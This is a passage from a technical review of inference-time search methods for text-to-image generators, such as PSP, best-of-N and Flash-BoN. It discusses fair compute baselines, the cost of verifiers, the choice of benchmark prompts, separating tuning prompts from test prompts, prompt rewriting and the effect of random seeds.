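The comparison covers PSP and seven other samplers at this budget, all with ImageReward as the verifier. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL took 64 steps per image, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow model, took 32. Among the seven, SVDD draws several possible next latents at every step and keeps the highest-scoring one. Noise trajectory search adjusts the noise of each step by trial and error. Rollover budget forcing tries new noises at a step until one improves the score, then moves to the next step. The table shows GenEval scores averaged over three runs.

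| Sampler | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 0.434 | 0.529 | 0.713 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.542 | 0.629 | 0.747 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 0.531 | 0.627 | 0.742 |
| DSearch | 0.506 | 0.589 | 0.704 |
| Noise trajectory search | 0.478 | 0.580 | 0.699 |
| Rollover budget forcing | 0.520 | 0.618 | 0.738 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.747 |
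| SVDD | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.719 |
| PSP | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.747 |

Five of the seven alternatives to best-of-4 scored below it on all three models. Compared only with single images, all seven would have looked useful on the two older models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PSP scored 14.0 points above a single image and best-of-4 scored 10.8 above, so the pruning added 3.2 points. The pruning added 1.6 points on SDXL and nothing on Stable Diffusion 3.5, although human raters slightly preferred PSP on the latter.

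These comparisons match denoising steps, so they leave out the extra scoring. PSP decodes and scores fourteen images (eight, then four, then two), and best-of-4 only four. Guimarães and Perona timed both on one H200 GPU:

| Model | Best-of-4 | PSP | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.65 s | 2.99 s | 4.70 s |
| SDXL | 12.48 s | 13.74 s | 23.90 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 35.97 s | 37.59 s | 71.71 s |

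On SDXL, each additional best-of-N image takes about 2.9 s, so PSP's extra 1.26 s is enough time for a little under half an image. A baseline with equal time would be about best-of-4.4, with five images for some prompts and four for the rest. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it would be best-of-4.7. If GenEval gains grow in proportion to $e_N$, the extra time raises the baseline to about 0.635 on SDXL and 0.551 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. PSP's lead then shrinks from 1.6 points to 1.0 on SDXL and from 3.2 to 2.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. PSP keeps most of its lead because ImageReward takes so little time. On SDXL, PSP needed more memory, with a peak of 13.3 GiB against 8.3 GiB for best-of-4.

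PSP can never outscore best-of-8 on the verifier when both use the same starting noises, because the sampler is deterministic and PSP's winner is always one of the eight images those noises would have produced. How close it comes depends on how well early scores predict final ones. Guimarães and Perona found that the best of eight candidates survived the cut at 25% about 80% of the time, and the best of four survived the cut at 50% about 90% of the time. When a cut removed the best candidate, a survivor was usually almost as good. The average loss from each cut was about 0.01 on the ImageReward scale, except on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it was larger.

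The normal formula overestimates best-of-8 on SDXL. It predicts an ImageReward score of 1.35, but PSP scored 1.22, and adding back what the two cuts lost puts best-of-8 at about 1.24. ImageReward evidently gives fewer very high scores than a normal distribution would, so larger pools gain less than $e_N$ predicts. The formula is useful for judging whether a reported gain is surprising, but comparisons should still use a measured baseline.

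Early scores may be less reliable on other generators. Yu and colleagues also prune a shrinking pool, using FLUX.1-dev and a budget of six full images. They found that reward models trained on finished images misrank unfinished ones and tend to favor cartoonish pictures, whose simple shapes and strong edges look sharp early. They therefore fine-tuned the reward models on unfinished images from 20,000 sampling runs. They report about twice the improvement of the best existing method at the same compute, although the six-image budget doesn't include the one-time fine-tuning.

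### The same search with equal passes and with equal time

Rawal and colleagues compared best-of-N with breadth-first search by both NFE and running time. Their breadth-first search uses the same resampling rule as the one in Guimarães and Perona's table, and the same schedule of selecting gently at first and more strictly later. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, a video model that they use for still images, breadth-first search was slightly ahead at the upper end of a range ending at 4,000 NFE, but best-of-N was ahead at equal running time. The same reversal appeared on GenEval and two other prompt-fidelity benchmarks, GenAI-Bench and UniGenBench.

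Every method had up to 300 seconds per prompt on H200 GPUs and processed candidates in batches of eight. One GPU generated images while another ran the verifier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This vision-language model has 7 billion parameters and writes a sentence or two of reasoning before it gives a score. The layout suits best-of-N, which can generate its next batch while the verifier scores the last one, but breadth-first search has to wait for the scores before choosing which latents to copy.

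To summarise a whole range of budgets in one number, Rawal and colleagues divide the area under the curve of score against time by the total time $B$:

$$A=\frac{1}{B}\int_0^B s(b)\,db ,$$

where $s(b)$ is the benchmark score after $b$ seconds. The table gives these areas for zero-order search, depth-first search (DFS), breadth-first search (BFS), best-of-N and Flash-BoN.

| Benchmark | Generator | Zero-order | DFS | BFS | Best-of-N | Flash-BoN |
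|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | Wan2.1 1.3B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GenAI-Bench | Wan2.1 14B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GenAI-Bench | FLUX.1-dev | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GenEval | Wan2.1 1.3B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| GenEval | Wan2.1 14B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GenEval | FLUX.1-dev | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
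| UniGenBench | Wan2.1 1.3B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| UniGenBench | Wan2.1 14B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| UniGenBench | FLUX.1-dev | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Plain best-of-N beat all three guided searches in every row, and breadth-first search came last in eight of the nine. Rawal and colleagues have an interest in this result because they propose Flash-BoN, a best-of-N method, and a slow verifier puts rivals that score images frequently at a disadvantage. Still, one of their choices probably helped breadth-first search. They report the average score of the four images that the verifier ranked highest, instead of the top score alone. Resampling leaves breadth-first search with several near-copies of its best image, so its top four score about as well as its top one, while three runners-up lower the average for best-of-N.

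Giving breadth-first search the shortcuts that Flash-BoN uses to speed up generation raised its area on GenAI-Bench from 0.49 to 0.55. This was still well below the 0.65 of best-of-N without shortcuts.

### How the price of scoring decides the ranking

Guimarães and Perona found that a guided method beat best-of-N on two of three generators, but Rawal and colleagues found that best-of-N beat every guided method they tried. The time it takes to score an image explains much of the difference. ImageReward is far faster than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has to generate its reasoning as text before giving a score.

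PSP's schedule shows where the balance tips. Let $r$ again be the time to decode and score an image divided by the time to generate it. PSP generates the equivalent of four images and scores fourteen. In the same time, best-of-N could generate and score

$$N'=\frac{4+14r}{1+r}$$

images. On SDXL, the measured times put $r$ at about 0.05, which gives the 4.4 images found above. At $r=2/3$ the formula gives exactly 8. From there on, PSP cannot win on the verifier's own score, because best-of-8 takes no longer and finishes all eight candidates that PSP could only sample. In practice the advantage disappears somewhat earlier, since PSP sometimes discards the best candidate. LLaVA-OneVision with Infinity-2B, at an $r$ of 0.63, comes close to this limit, and the PRIS verifier with FLUX.1-dev, at 3.2, far exceeds it.

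The same trade-off applies to the choice of verifier. Rawal and colleagues ran Flash-BoN with four vision-language models as verifiers on 100 GenAI-Bench prompts and gave each the same time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best. The 3-billion version scored images too inaccurately, and the 72-billion version took so long to score each image that it left time for far fewer candidates. A method's ranking is therefore specific to a particular pairing of generator and verifier, and anyone who changes either has to measure the baseline again.

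In both studies, extra compute is better used to try new starting noises than to refine a few promising ones. In one of Rawal and colleagues' examples, the eight particles of a breadth-first search ended up as nearly identical pictures. Across their methods and generators, the variety of a candidate pool had a correlation of 0.75 with the final score. PSP and Flash-BoN both widen the pool by using less compute on each candidate.

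### One budget or a whole curve

Guimarães and Perona's table covers a single budget. They extended the comparison between PSP and best-of-N up to a multiplier of 16, and PSP still scored higher on ImageReward. But they report the other six methods only at a multiplier of 4, which may have been too small a budget for some of them to work.

Rollover budget forcing, for example, divides the total NFE evenly into a quota for each denoising step. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (a different Kim from the one behind PRIS) introduced it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing*. At each step, the sampler draws candidates for the next latent one at a time. As soon as one has a higher estimated score than the best so far, the sampler moves on and adds any unused quota to the next step's. If the quota runs out first, it continues from the best candidate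 it has tried. Flow models normally sample without fresh noise, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues also add noise to the sampler to make the candidates differ.

They tested it with FLUX on 100 prompts that ask for exact numbers of objects, using ten denoising steps per image. An object detector counted the objects and served as the verifier. The table shows the share of images with every count correct.

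| NFE | Best-of-N | Rollover budget forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The methods look equal in the top row but differ by 29 points in the bottom row, so a paper that reported only one row would reach a different conclusion depending on which it chose. Guimarães and Perona gave rollover budget forcing four evaluations per denoising step, close to the five in the top row, where the sampler also gains nothing over best-of-N. Their finding that it falls slightly behind is therefore compatible with its success at larger budgets.

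The curve depends on the horizontal axis as well. Best-of-N scores one image for every ten passes, while rollover budget forcing scores about one per pass, and each score here requires an object detector and a segmentation model. On an axis of verifier calls, the curves cross. With 50 calls, best-of-N gets 0.58 and rollover budget forcing 0.41. With 100 calls both get 0.59, and beyond that rollover budget forcing pulls ahead, because best-of-N has almost stopped improving. Running time lies somewhere between these two extremes. (The detector also judges the final accuracy. On VQAScore, which played no part in the search, the lead was never more than 0.024.)

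The ranking of two guided methods can also change with the budget. Zhang and colleagues generated images of given ImageNet classes and found that the pruning form of breadth-first search did better at small budgets and the resampling form did better at large ones. This is probably because pruning can only choose among its starting noises, while resampling keeps creating new latents that may outscore all of them. A comparison at a single budget could therefore favor either method, depending on the budget.

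The area under a curve avoids that choice but gives equal weight to every budget from zero to the maximum, including budgets too small for a method to return anything. On GenAI-Bench with FLUX.1-dev, Rawal and colleagues report a score of 0.727 for best-of-N after 90 seconds and an area of 0.594 over the full 300 seconds. If the score did not fall after 90 seconds, the remaining 210 seconds contribute at least 0.509 to the area. The average over the first 90 seconds is then at most 0.28, much lower than any plausible score for ordinary FLUX images, so the calculation apparently uses a score of zero until the first batch is finished.

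Much of the difference in area between best-of-N and breadth-first search may therefore come from how soon each returns its first images. This timing matters to a user who might stop the run early, but someone with a fixed budget of 300 seconds needs the right-hand end of the curve. A paper can serve both readers by printing the curve, with running time on the horizontal axis and best-of-N measured at every doubling of $N$.

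### Settings that do not suit the budget

To fit every method into one budget, researchers often have to change settings that a method's developers chose for a different budget. At a multiplier of 4, Guimarães and Perona set both the beam and the tree width of DSearch to 2, which leaves almost no room to narrow the beam or search the tree. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored 0.704 with these settings, below the 0.713 of a single image. We can infer little from this result about how DSearch would perform with the compute needed to generate 16 or 32 images.

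Methods that copy latents depend on fresh noise, which is also a problem on flow models because too much of it harms the images. Guimarães and Perona tried several noise levels on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and chose the largest that did not lower the average ImageReward score. That level was very small, so copies of a latent probably end as nearly the same image, and four particles give fewer than four distinct images to choose from. Yu and colleagues found that their noisy sampler scored well below the ordinary deterministic one, even with three times as many steps. They conclude that search methods built for diffusion models often lose to best-of-N on flow models at equal compute. This conclusion holds for flow models sampled this way, and a better noisy sampler could change it.

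Small settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In Guimarães and Perona's table, breadth-first search is Feynman-Kac steering with a resampling rule that has less randomness and selection that becomes stricter during the run. These two changes raised the GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.531 to 0.564, a gain of 3.3 points, which is about as large as PSP's lead over best-of-4.

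Adjusting the baseline is usually fairer than adjusting the method. Best-of-N has only one setting, the number of images, so it can match any budget to within one image. An experimenter can run DSearch with its recommended settings, measure how long it takes, and then generate as many best-of-N images as fit into that time. This approach doesn't compare two methods with very different budgets at the same budget, but it can still measure how much each improves on best-of-N at its own budget.

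A method can also waste part of a matched budget. In *Verifier Threshold*, Sundaresha, Haridas and colleagues (2026) counted how many passes rollover budget forcing uses at each of ten denoising steps. The method moves to the next step after any improvement, however slight, so it uses few passes early on and carries most of the unused quota forward. Quota can't roll over past the last step, so a large share of the budget ends up there, long after the layout of the picture is settled. They call this compute dumping and found that it persisted at budgets of up to 500 NFE. The extra tries at the last step raised the verifier score only a little.

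Their fix, also called Verifier-Threshold, moves to the next step only when the score has risen by at least a set margin, which keeps the sampler at the early steps for longer. They ran it on FLUX-Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and timed every method on an AMD MI300X GPU. The rows below use VQAScore as the verifier, and the unit of time is how long Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes to generate one image.

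| Method | NFE | Time | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 80 | 18.7 | 70.5% |
| Best-of-N | 160 | 27.1 | 71.9% |
| Rollover budget forcing | 80 | 27.0 | 71.8% |
| Verifier-Threshold | 80 | 25.9 | 76.1% |

At 80 NFE, rollover budget forcing leads best-of-N by 1.2 points. But it takes as long as best-of-N with 160 NFE, and the lead disappears when the two are compared at equal time. Verifier-Threshold still leads best-of-N by about four points. With ImageReward as the verifier, it scored 76.8% in 18.7 units of time, while best-of-N scored 72.5% in 26.4. A guided search can therefore beat best-of-N at equal time when it uses its compute on the right steps. However, Sundaresha and colleagues derived the margin from verifier scores on the GenEval prompts themselves.

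In the same experiments, batching reduced the time per image. One FLUX-Schnell image took 4.7 units of time and a batch of four took 9.7, so best-of-4 took about twice as long as one image instead of four times as long. It raised the GenEval score from 62.3% to 70.6%. Rollover budget forcing at the same 40 NFE took 12.8 units and reached 70.1%.

### Budgets that vary from prompt to prompt

Some methods, such as depth-first search, use more compute on some prompts than on others. Zhang and colleagues divided 300 prompts about the colours of objects into four groups by difficulty and found that depth-first search used more compute as difficulty increased. Across five sets of prompts, it matched best-of-N with up to half the compute. Best-of-N used the same $N$ for every prompt in that comparison, so the saving may come from the search, from varying the compute per prompt, or from both.

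An example shows how much the uneven budget can do alone. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% chance that any one image is correct, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that the verifier always recognises a correct image. Best-of-4 succeeds on almost all easy prompts and on $1-0.8^4=59\%$ of the hard ones, or about 80% overall. Now let best-of-N stop at the first correct image, with a limit of eight. It needs an average of 1.1 images for an easy prompt and

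$$\frac{1-0.8^8}{0.2}\approx4.2$$

for a hard one, or 2.6 overall. It succeeds on 83% of the hard prompts and about 92% of all prompts. This baseline gains 12 points with a third less compute, and it never looks at an unfinished image.

The right baseline for an adaptive search is therefore a best-of-N that can also stop early, with a threshold set so that both methods use the same average time across all prompts. To isolate the effect of the search itself, an experimenter can record how long the adaptive method spent on each prompt and give best-of-N exactly that time for the same prompt. If the search still wins, its advantage comes from finding better images rather than from how it divides time among prompts. Real verifiers make mistakes, so early stopping will help less than in the example, but the same mistakes affect both methods.

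A fixed limit per prompt does not test whether a method can save time on easy prompts and use it on hard ones. Rawal and colleagues gave each prompt its own 300 seconds, so depth-first search could not do this, and its poor result there does not contradict the saving Zhang and colleagues reported. A fixed limit is appropriate for a user waiting for one picture, and an average budget for a service that handles many prompts at once.

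The budgets in a results table may also be upper limits. Verifier-Threshold ends as soon as it passes the last denoising step, so a run with a limit of 80 NFE can use fewer. For such methods, papers should report the average compute used and a high percentile, such as the 95th, because two methods with the same average can differ widely in how long the slowest prompts take.

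## Using the same prompts and keeping tuning prompts apart

The choice of prompts affects how large a gain looks and sometimes which method scores higher. Researchers mostly use a few public prompt sets. These contain different kinds of prompts and are scored on different scales, so scores from different sets are not directly comparable.

### What the prompt sets test

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) fills templates with the names of everyday objects to make prompts like "a photo of a red bus". An object detector looks for the objects, and a second model classifies their colours. An image counts as correct only if it shows everything in the prompt. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) collects prompts from professional designers. Its usual metric, VQAScore, is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt. *Pref-GRPO* (2025)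 introduces UniGenBench, which splits each prompt into one to five test points that a multimodal language model checks one by one. DrawBench, an older set from Google, has no automatic checker, so each team chooses its own.

| Prompt set | Prompts | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 553 | one or two objects, some with a count, colour or position |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,600 | everyday scenes, about half of them needing comparison, counting or logic |
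| UniGenBench | 600 | 10 main skills, divided into 27 narrower ones |
| DrawBench | 200 | short and often deliberately awkward requests in 11 categories |

Even with the same prompts, the overall score depends on how it is averaged. GenEval has six tasks with 80 to 100 prompts each, and its overall score is the average of the six task scores. Averaging over all 553 prompts instead would lower Ghosh and colleagues' score for SDXL by 1.3 points, almost as much as PSP's 1.6-point lead over best-of-4 on that model.

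GenEval has also become easy for the best systems. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly refines its images, scores 0.94 overall, with 100% on the two-object task and 98% on colours, which leaves a better method little room to improve on those two tasks. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes by GenEval's checker. In Guimarães and Perona's study, human raters and GenEval accepted nearly the same share of single SDXL images (53.1% and 52.9%), but on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, humans accepted 78.7% and GenEval only 71.3%.

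*EPIC* (2026), another inference-time method, reports a larger discrepancy. GenEval rejected 227 of EPIC's images, but GPT-5.5, a language model that can read images, judged 190 of them correct. EPIC's main results therefore use GenEval 2, a newer set. But the audit covered only EPIC's rejected images, so it does not show how many accepted images were wrong, or whether the two methods that beat EPIC on the original GenEval would have gained as much from having their rejected images rejudged.

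### How difficulty sets the size of a gain

Suppose one image satisfies a prompt with probability $p$ and the verifier always recognises a correct image. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.

| One image | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 | Gain from 1 to 4 | Gain from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 14 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 44 points | 6 points |
| 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 5 points | 0 points |

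The same method gains 5, 14 or 44 points depending only on the prompts. The last column matters more when comparing two alignment methods. If a method is as good as doubling the number of images, it leads by 15 points on the hard prompts and has no lead on the easy ones.

The gain over a single image is largest at

$$p^{*}=1-N^{-1/(N-1)},$$

which is 37% for best-of-4 and 17% for best-of-16. Larger budgets therefore show their worth on harder prompts, and a set that suits a small budget may be too easy for a large one.

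The same method can produce different gains on two prompt sets even when their baseline scores match. If every prompt in a set has a 50% chance of success per image, best-of-4 gains 44 points. If half the prompts have a 5% chance and half have 95%, a single image still scores 50% on average, but best-of-4 gains only 9 points.

Real prompt sets are mixed in this way. *UniGenBench++* (2025), the later version of UniGenBench, lists models that score about 90% on some skills and about 70% on others. Scores on GenEval's tasks differ even more. The table applies the formula to Ghosh and colleagues' SDXL results for each task, as if all prompts within a task were equally hard.

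| GenEval task | One image | Best-of-4 with a perfect verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Counting | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Two objects with two colours | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The average gain is 0.27, but Guimarães and Perona measured only 0.10 for best-of-4 on this model. Part of the shortfall must come from ImageReward, which often fails to pick the correct image. The rest comes from treating all prompts within a task as equally hard, since a mixture of easy and hard prompts gains less than a uniform set with the same average. A paper that tested only counting could still report about three times the gain of one that tested only colours, with the same method and budget.

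### Which prompts favour which method

Prompts also differ in how early one can tell whether an unfinished image will satisfy them, which can favour one type of method over another. Rawal and colleagues split their GenAI-Bench results for the small Wan2.1 model into ten categories, and Flash-BoN led in all of them. Its gains were largest on spatial relations, comparisons and relations between parts, where the usual failure is a wrong layout and a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a correct one. Its lead was narrower on counting and attributes, which are harder to judge from a rough draft.

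Among the guided searches, breadth-first search came closest on counting and attributes. Rawal and colleagues suggest that partly generated images contain useful information about both. They think early scoring mostly wastes time for negation and statements about "every" object, because correctness there depends on the whole image.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them. The categories also overlap, since GenAI-Bench has over 5,000 skill tags for 1,600 prompts, or about three per prompt. A lead in ten categories is therefore weaker evidence than ten separate wins. Still, the pattern fits the results of rollover budget forcing, which had its large lead over best-of-N on prompts that asked for exact numbers of objects. A team could reasonably prefer guided search if it tests only on counting, or best-of-N if it tests on layouts.

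### Running on a subset

Running a full prompt set takes a lot of compute when the time budget per prompt is long. Rawal and colleagues compared five methods at 300 seconds per prompt on two GPUs, so all 1,600 GenAI-Bench prompts would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours per generator. They instead used a fixed random sample of 300, which takes 250 GPU-hours, and another 300 of UniGenBench's 600 prompts. They ran GenEval in full.

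Because every method gets the same 300 prompts, no method benefits from an easier sample. The price is precision. Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between two methods. Leaving aside the randomness of the seeds, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ prompts, as an estimate for the full set of $N_P$, is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1-\frac{n}{N_P}} .$$

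With $s=0.3$, the error is 1.6 points for a sample of 300 GenAI-Bench prompts and 1.2 points for 300 from UniGenBench. But readers usually care about new prompts of the same kind, and the second factor doesn't apply to those. The error is then 1.7 points for either sample of 300, compared with 0.75 for all 1,600 GenAI-Bench prompts.

Rawal and colleagues compared verifiers and ways of ranking candidates on only 100 prompts. Sampling errors are about 1.7 times as large with 100 prompts as with 300, so small gaps between neighbouring curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

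Scores from two different subsets are harder to compare. Kim and colleagues also tested best-of-N with FLUX.1-dev on GenAI-Bench, using 320 prompts. They report a VQAScore of 0.783, while Rawal and colleagues report 0.727 after 90 seconds. If scores for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the averages of two random subsets of this size will typically differ by about 0.02 by chance. The rest of the gap probably comes from the procedure. Kim and colleagues selected images with VQAScore itself and reported the best image's score, while Rawal and colleagues selected with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaged the scores of its top four.

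The share of difficult prompts in a subset can also affect the measured improvement. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) found that generators improved clearly on GenAI-Bench's basic prompts between 2022 and 2023 but less on the advanced ones. Taking the same fraction of prompts from each category preserves the full set's mix, and publishing the list of chosen prompts lets other teams run the same test.

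Researchers can also choose prompts and generators to suit a method. Kim and colleagues picked benchmarks on which images often satisfy only part of the prompt, and excluded generators that followed prompts poorly. This is a sensible way to test PRIS, which repairs partial failures, but the gains may be smaller on prompts the generator already handles well or cannot handle at all.

### Tuning on other prompts

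Most alignment methods have settings, such as when to prune or how strongly to favour high scores. If researchers choose these settings on the test prompts, the winning setting will owe its score partly to luck. Suppose 16 settings are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 1.8 points too high on average, by the $e_N$ formula for best-of-N. This inflation is larger than PSP's lead over best-of-4 on SDXL. It is smaller when the settings are tested on the same prompts and seeds, because they share some of their error. It disappears when the winning setting is scored on fresh prompts and seeds, because the errors that helped it win don't carry over.

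Guimarães and Perona kept tuning prompts separate from evaluation prompts when they searched for better pruning schedules. For the search, they took 100 prompts from the ImageReward benchmark, ran 32 seeds for each and saved the verifier's score at every step. Because their sampler is deterministic, they could compute what any schedule would have returned without generating more images. Generating and scoring the saved runs for Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 39 GPU-hours, and the search took 40 minutes without a GPU.

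The search allowed up to four cuts, at 15 possible times and with seven possible pool sizes. That makes almost 50,000 schedules, before removing those that exceed the budget of four images. With so many candidates and only 100 prompts, the best schedule's score almost certainly overstated how good it was. On GenEval, the tuned schedules scored little or no higher than the default. If Guimarães and Perona had searched on GenEval itself, readers could not have told whether a higher score there reflected a real improvement or a chance fit to its prompts.

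Rawal and colleagues also kept the 120 prompts used to find Flash-BoN's shortcuts separate from the test set. They took them from general collections and from the training portions of benchmarks such as GenEval. Training and test prompts built from the same templates are not fully independent, since "a photo of a red bus" and "a photo of a blue bus" test nearly the same thing. The risk of tuning to the test set is small here, because the search rewarded speed and similarity to the full-quality image and never used a benchmark score. When Rawal and colleagues repeated the search with 100 GenAI-Bench prompts from a non-overlapping split, they found similar shortcuts, with comparable speed and a similarity of 0.64 instead of 0.60.

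Their procedure for choosing among drafts is less clearly separated from the test. They compared its settings on 100 random GenAI-Bench prompts and do not say whether these overlap with the 300 test prompts. If they drew both samples independently from the full set, about 19 prompts would appear in both. Any inflation is probably slight, since the whole procedure raised the area under the curve by only 0.014 to 0.016. The risk of inflation is greater for Verifier-Threshold, because its margin was derived from the GenEval prompts themselves.

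### Equal effort for the baseline

A comparison is unfair if only the new method gets tuned, even when the tuning prompts are kept separate. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator, using the same network architecture and a random search of each one's settings. With enough tuning and restarts, most of them reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original GAN. Many published improvements may therefore have come from larger tuning budgets. Reproducing the experiments takes almost seven GPU-years, which helps explain why few teams had attempted such a comparison.

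Lucic and colleagues note that giving every method the same number of trials favours those with few settings, because they have fewer combinations to search. They consider this fair, since anyone who adopts a method has to do the same search.

Tuning one setting can change a ranking. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same diffusion model 25 times with different seeds and ranked the resulting networks by FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. When they then tuned the strength of classifier-free guidance separately for each network and each sampling seed, eight of the 25 networks moved by at least five places. Small changes could reorder the networks because they were nearly equal to begin with, as the leading methods in an inference-time comparison often are.

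Best-of-N also depends on its sampler's settings. With a budget of 400 denoising steps, it can generate 8 images with 50 steps each or 16 with 25. Strong guidance tends to make the images for a prompt more alike, so the strength that gives the best single image may be too high for best-of-N, which relies on variety. An experimenter who tries 20 configurations of a new method should try up to 20 of the baseline on the same tuning prompts, and report how many were tried for each.

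Guimarães and Perona's main comparison is fairly even in this respect. It uses the recommended settings for Feynman-Kac steering, and PSP's default schedule instead of the tuned ones. They also chose the noise level for Stable Diffusion 3.5 using the ImageReward prompts, not GenEval. But for several other methods, they used settings that fitted the budget and did not search for better ones.

### Methods that rewrite the prompt

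When a method changes the prompt, the evaluator must still score the images against the original request, because a rewrite can make the task easier. If a user asks for a clock with no hands and the rewriter asks for a round clock on a white wall, an ordinary clock matches the rewrite but not the request. A rewrite can also add details the user never wanted, and an image should not lose points for leaving them out. In PRIS, Kim and colleagues correctly give the revised prompt to the generator and the original to the reward model.

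When a method rewrites prompts, its baseline needs a rewriter too. Kim and colleagues twice compared best-of-N with PRIS, which revises the prompt after generating half its images. They used the original prompts first, then had a language model add detail to every prompt without seeing any images. The table gives VQAScores for FLUX.1-dev, with 20 images each for best-of-N and PRIS.

| Starting prompt | One image | Best-of-N | PRIS | Lead of PRIS |
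|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.718 | 0.783 | 0.854 | 0.071 |
| Expanded | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.853 | 0.024 |

Prompt expansion raised best-of-N's score by 0.046 and left PRIS's unchanged, so about two thirds of PRIS's original lead came from merely having a rewriter. On DA-Score, a fidelity measure not used for selection, the lead fell from 0.025 to 0.003.

These comparisons match the number of forward passes, not running time. In the matched-time test described earlier, PRIS scored 0.834 in about 540 seconds, but best-of-N used only the original prompts. With expanded prompts, best-of-N scored 0.829 from 20 images, which take about 260 seconds to generate. Expansion and scoring add to that time, but probably not enough to double it. So on still images, best-of-N might well catch up with PRIS if it had both expanded prompts and equal time.

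PRIS does better on video. On tests of controllability and creativity using the smaller Wan2.1 model, PRIS scored 65.5 and best-of-N scored 57.7, both with expanded prompts. The analysis of repeated failures also seems to matter more for video. When Kim and colleagues instead revised the prompt for each sample separately, the image score barely changed, from 0.854 to 0.853, but the video score fell from 0.754 to 0.619.

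Guimarães and Perona separated the effect of wording from the effect of noise. They used ChatGPT 5.2 to write 24 versions of each GenEval prompt, varying the setting, lighting and camera angle while keeping the required objects, counts, colours and positions. They then used PSP and best-of-4 to choose among these versions, with the same initial noise for every version of a prompt. Both methods had the same rewrites, so any difference between their results comes from the search.

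| Model | One rewrite | Best-of-4 over rewrites | PSP over rewrites | Best-of-4 over seeds, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.391 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| SDXL | 0.501 | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.629 |

PSP beat best-of-4 by 2.1 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 on SDXL. Choosing among four wordings raised the score about as much as choosing among four noises, but a single image from a rewrite scored three to four points below one from the original prompt, so even PSP with rewrites did worse than plain best-of-4 with the original prompt.

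GenEval's checks remain usable here because they test only the required objects and their properties, which the rewrites preserve. They may still give somewhat lower scores to images from rewritten prompts. A busy street scene can contain extra objects that cause an exact count to fail, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the detector is less accurate on simple artistic renderings than on photographs. Since a rewriter can lower scores as well as raise them, the baseline should run both with and without it.

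## How much the random seed changes the score

Running a method twice on the same prompts with different seeds gives two different scores. Published findings on the size of this effect seem to conflict, mostly because they concern different claims. One is that a new seed changes a single image, and another is that it changes a benchmark average. The strongest is that certain seeds give better images across many prompts, so a user could pick a good seed once and keep it.

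### One image

The seed clearly matters for a single image. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) describes 1,000 comparisons of an image with two variants, one made with a different seed and the other with a different style word in the prompt. Changing the seed altered the image more on every similarity measure used.

The random seed often determines whether the image is correct. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024), Stable Diffusion 2.1 received prompts for two objects. One seed gave 14 correct images out of 16, and another gave only 3. The seed's noise seems to affect correctness through the layout. Each seed tended to put objects in the same areas of the picture, whatever the objects were, and some of these layouts left more room than others.

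### Seeds that do better on many prompts

Li and colleagues then generated 480 images with each of five seeds, using prompts that asked for four objects, and had a vision-language model count the objects. The seeds scored 41.0%, 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3%. The standard deviation of these scores was 5.1 points, compared with about 2.1 expected by chance if the seed made no difference. Nearly all of the excess comes from the seed that scored 41.0%, since the other four scores differ by about as much as chance would produce. On 120 images per seed of object categories not in the first test, the best and worst seeds scored 38.3% and 17.5%.

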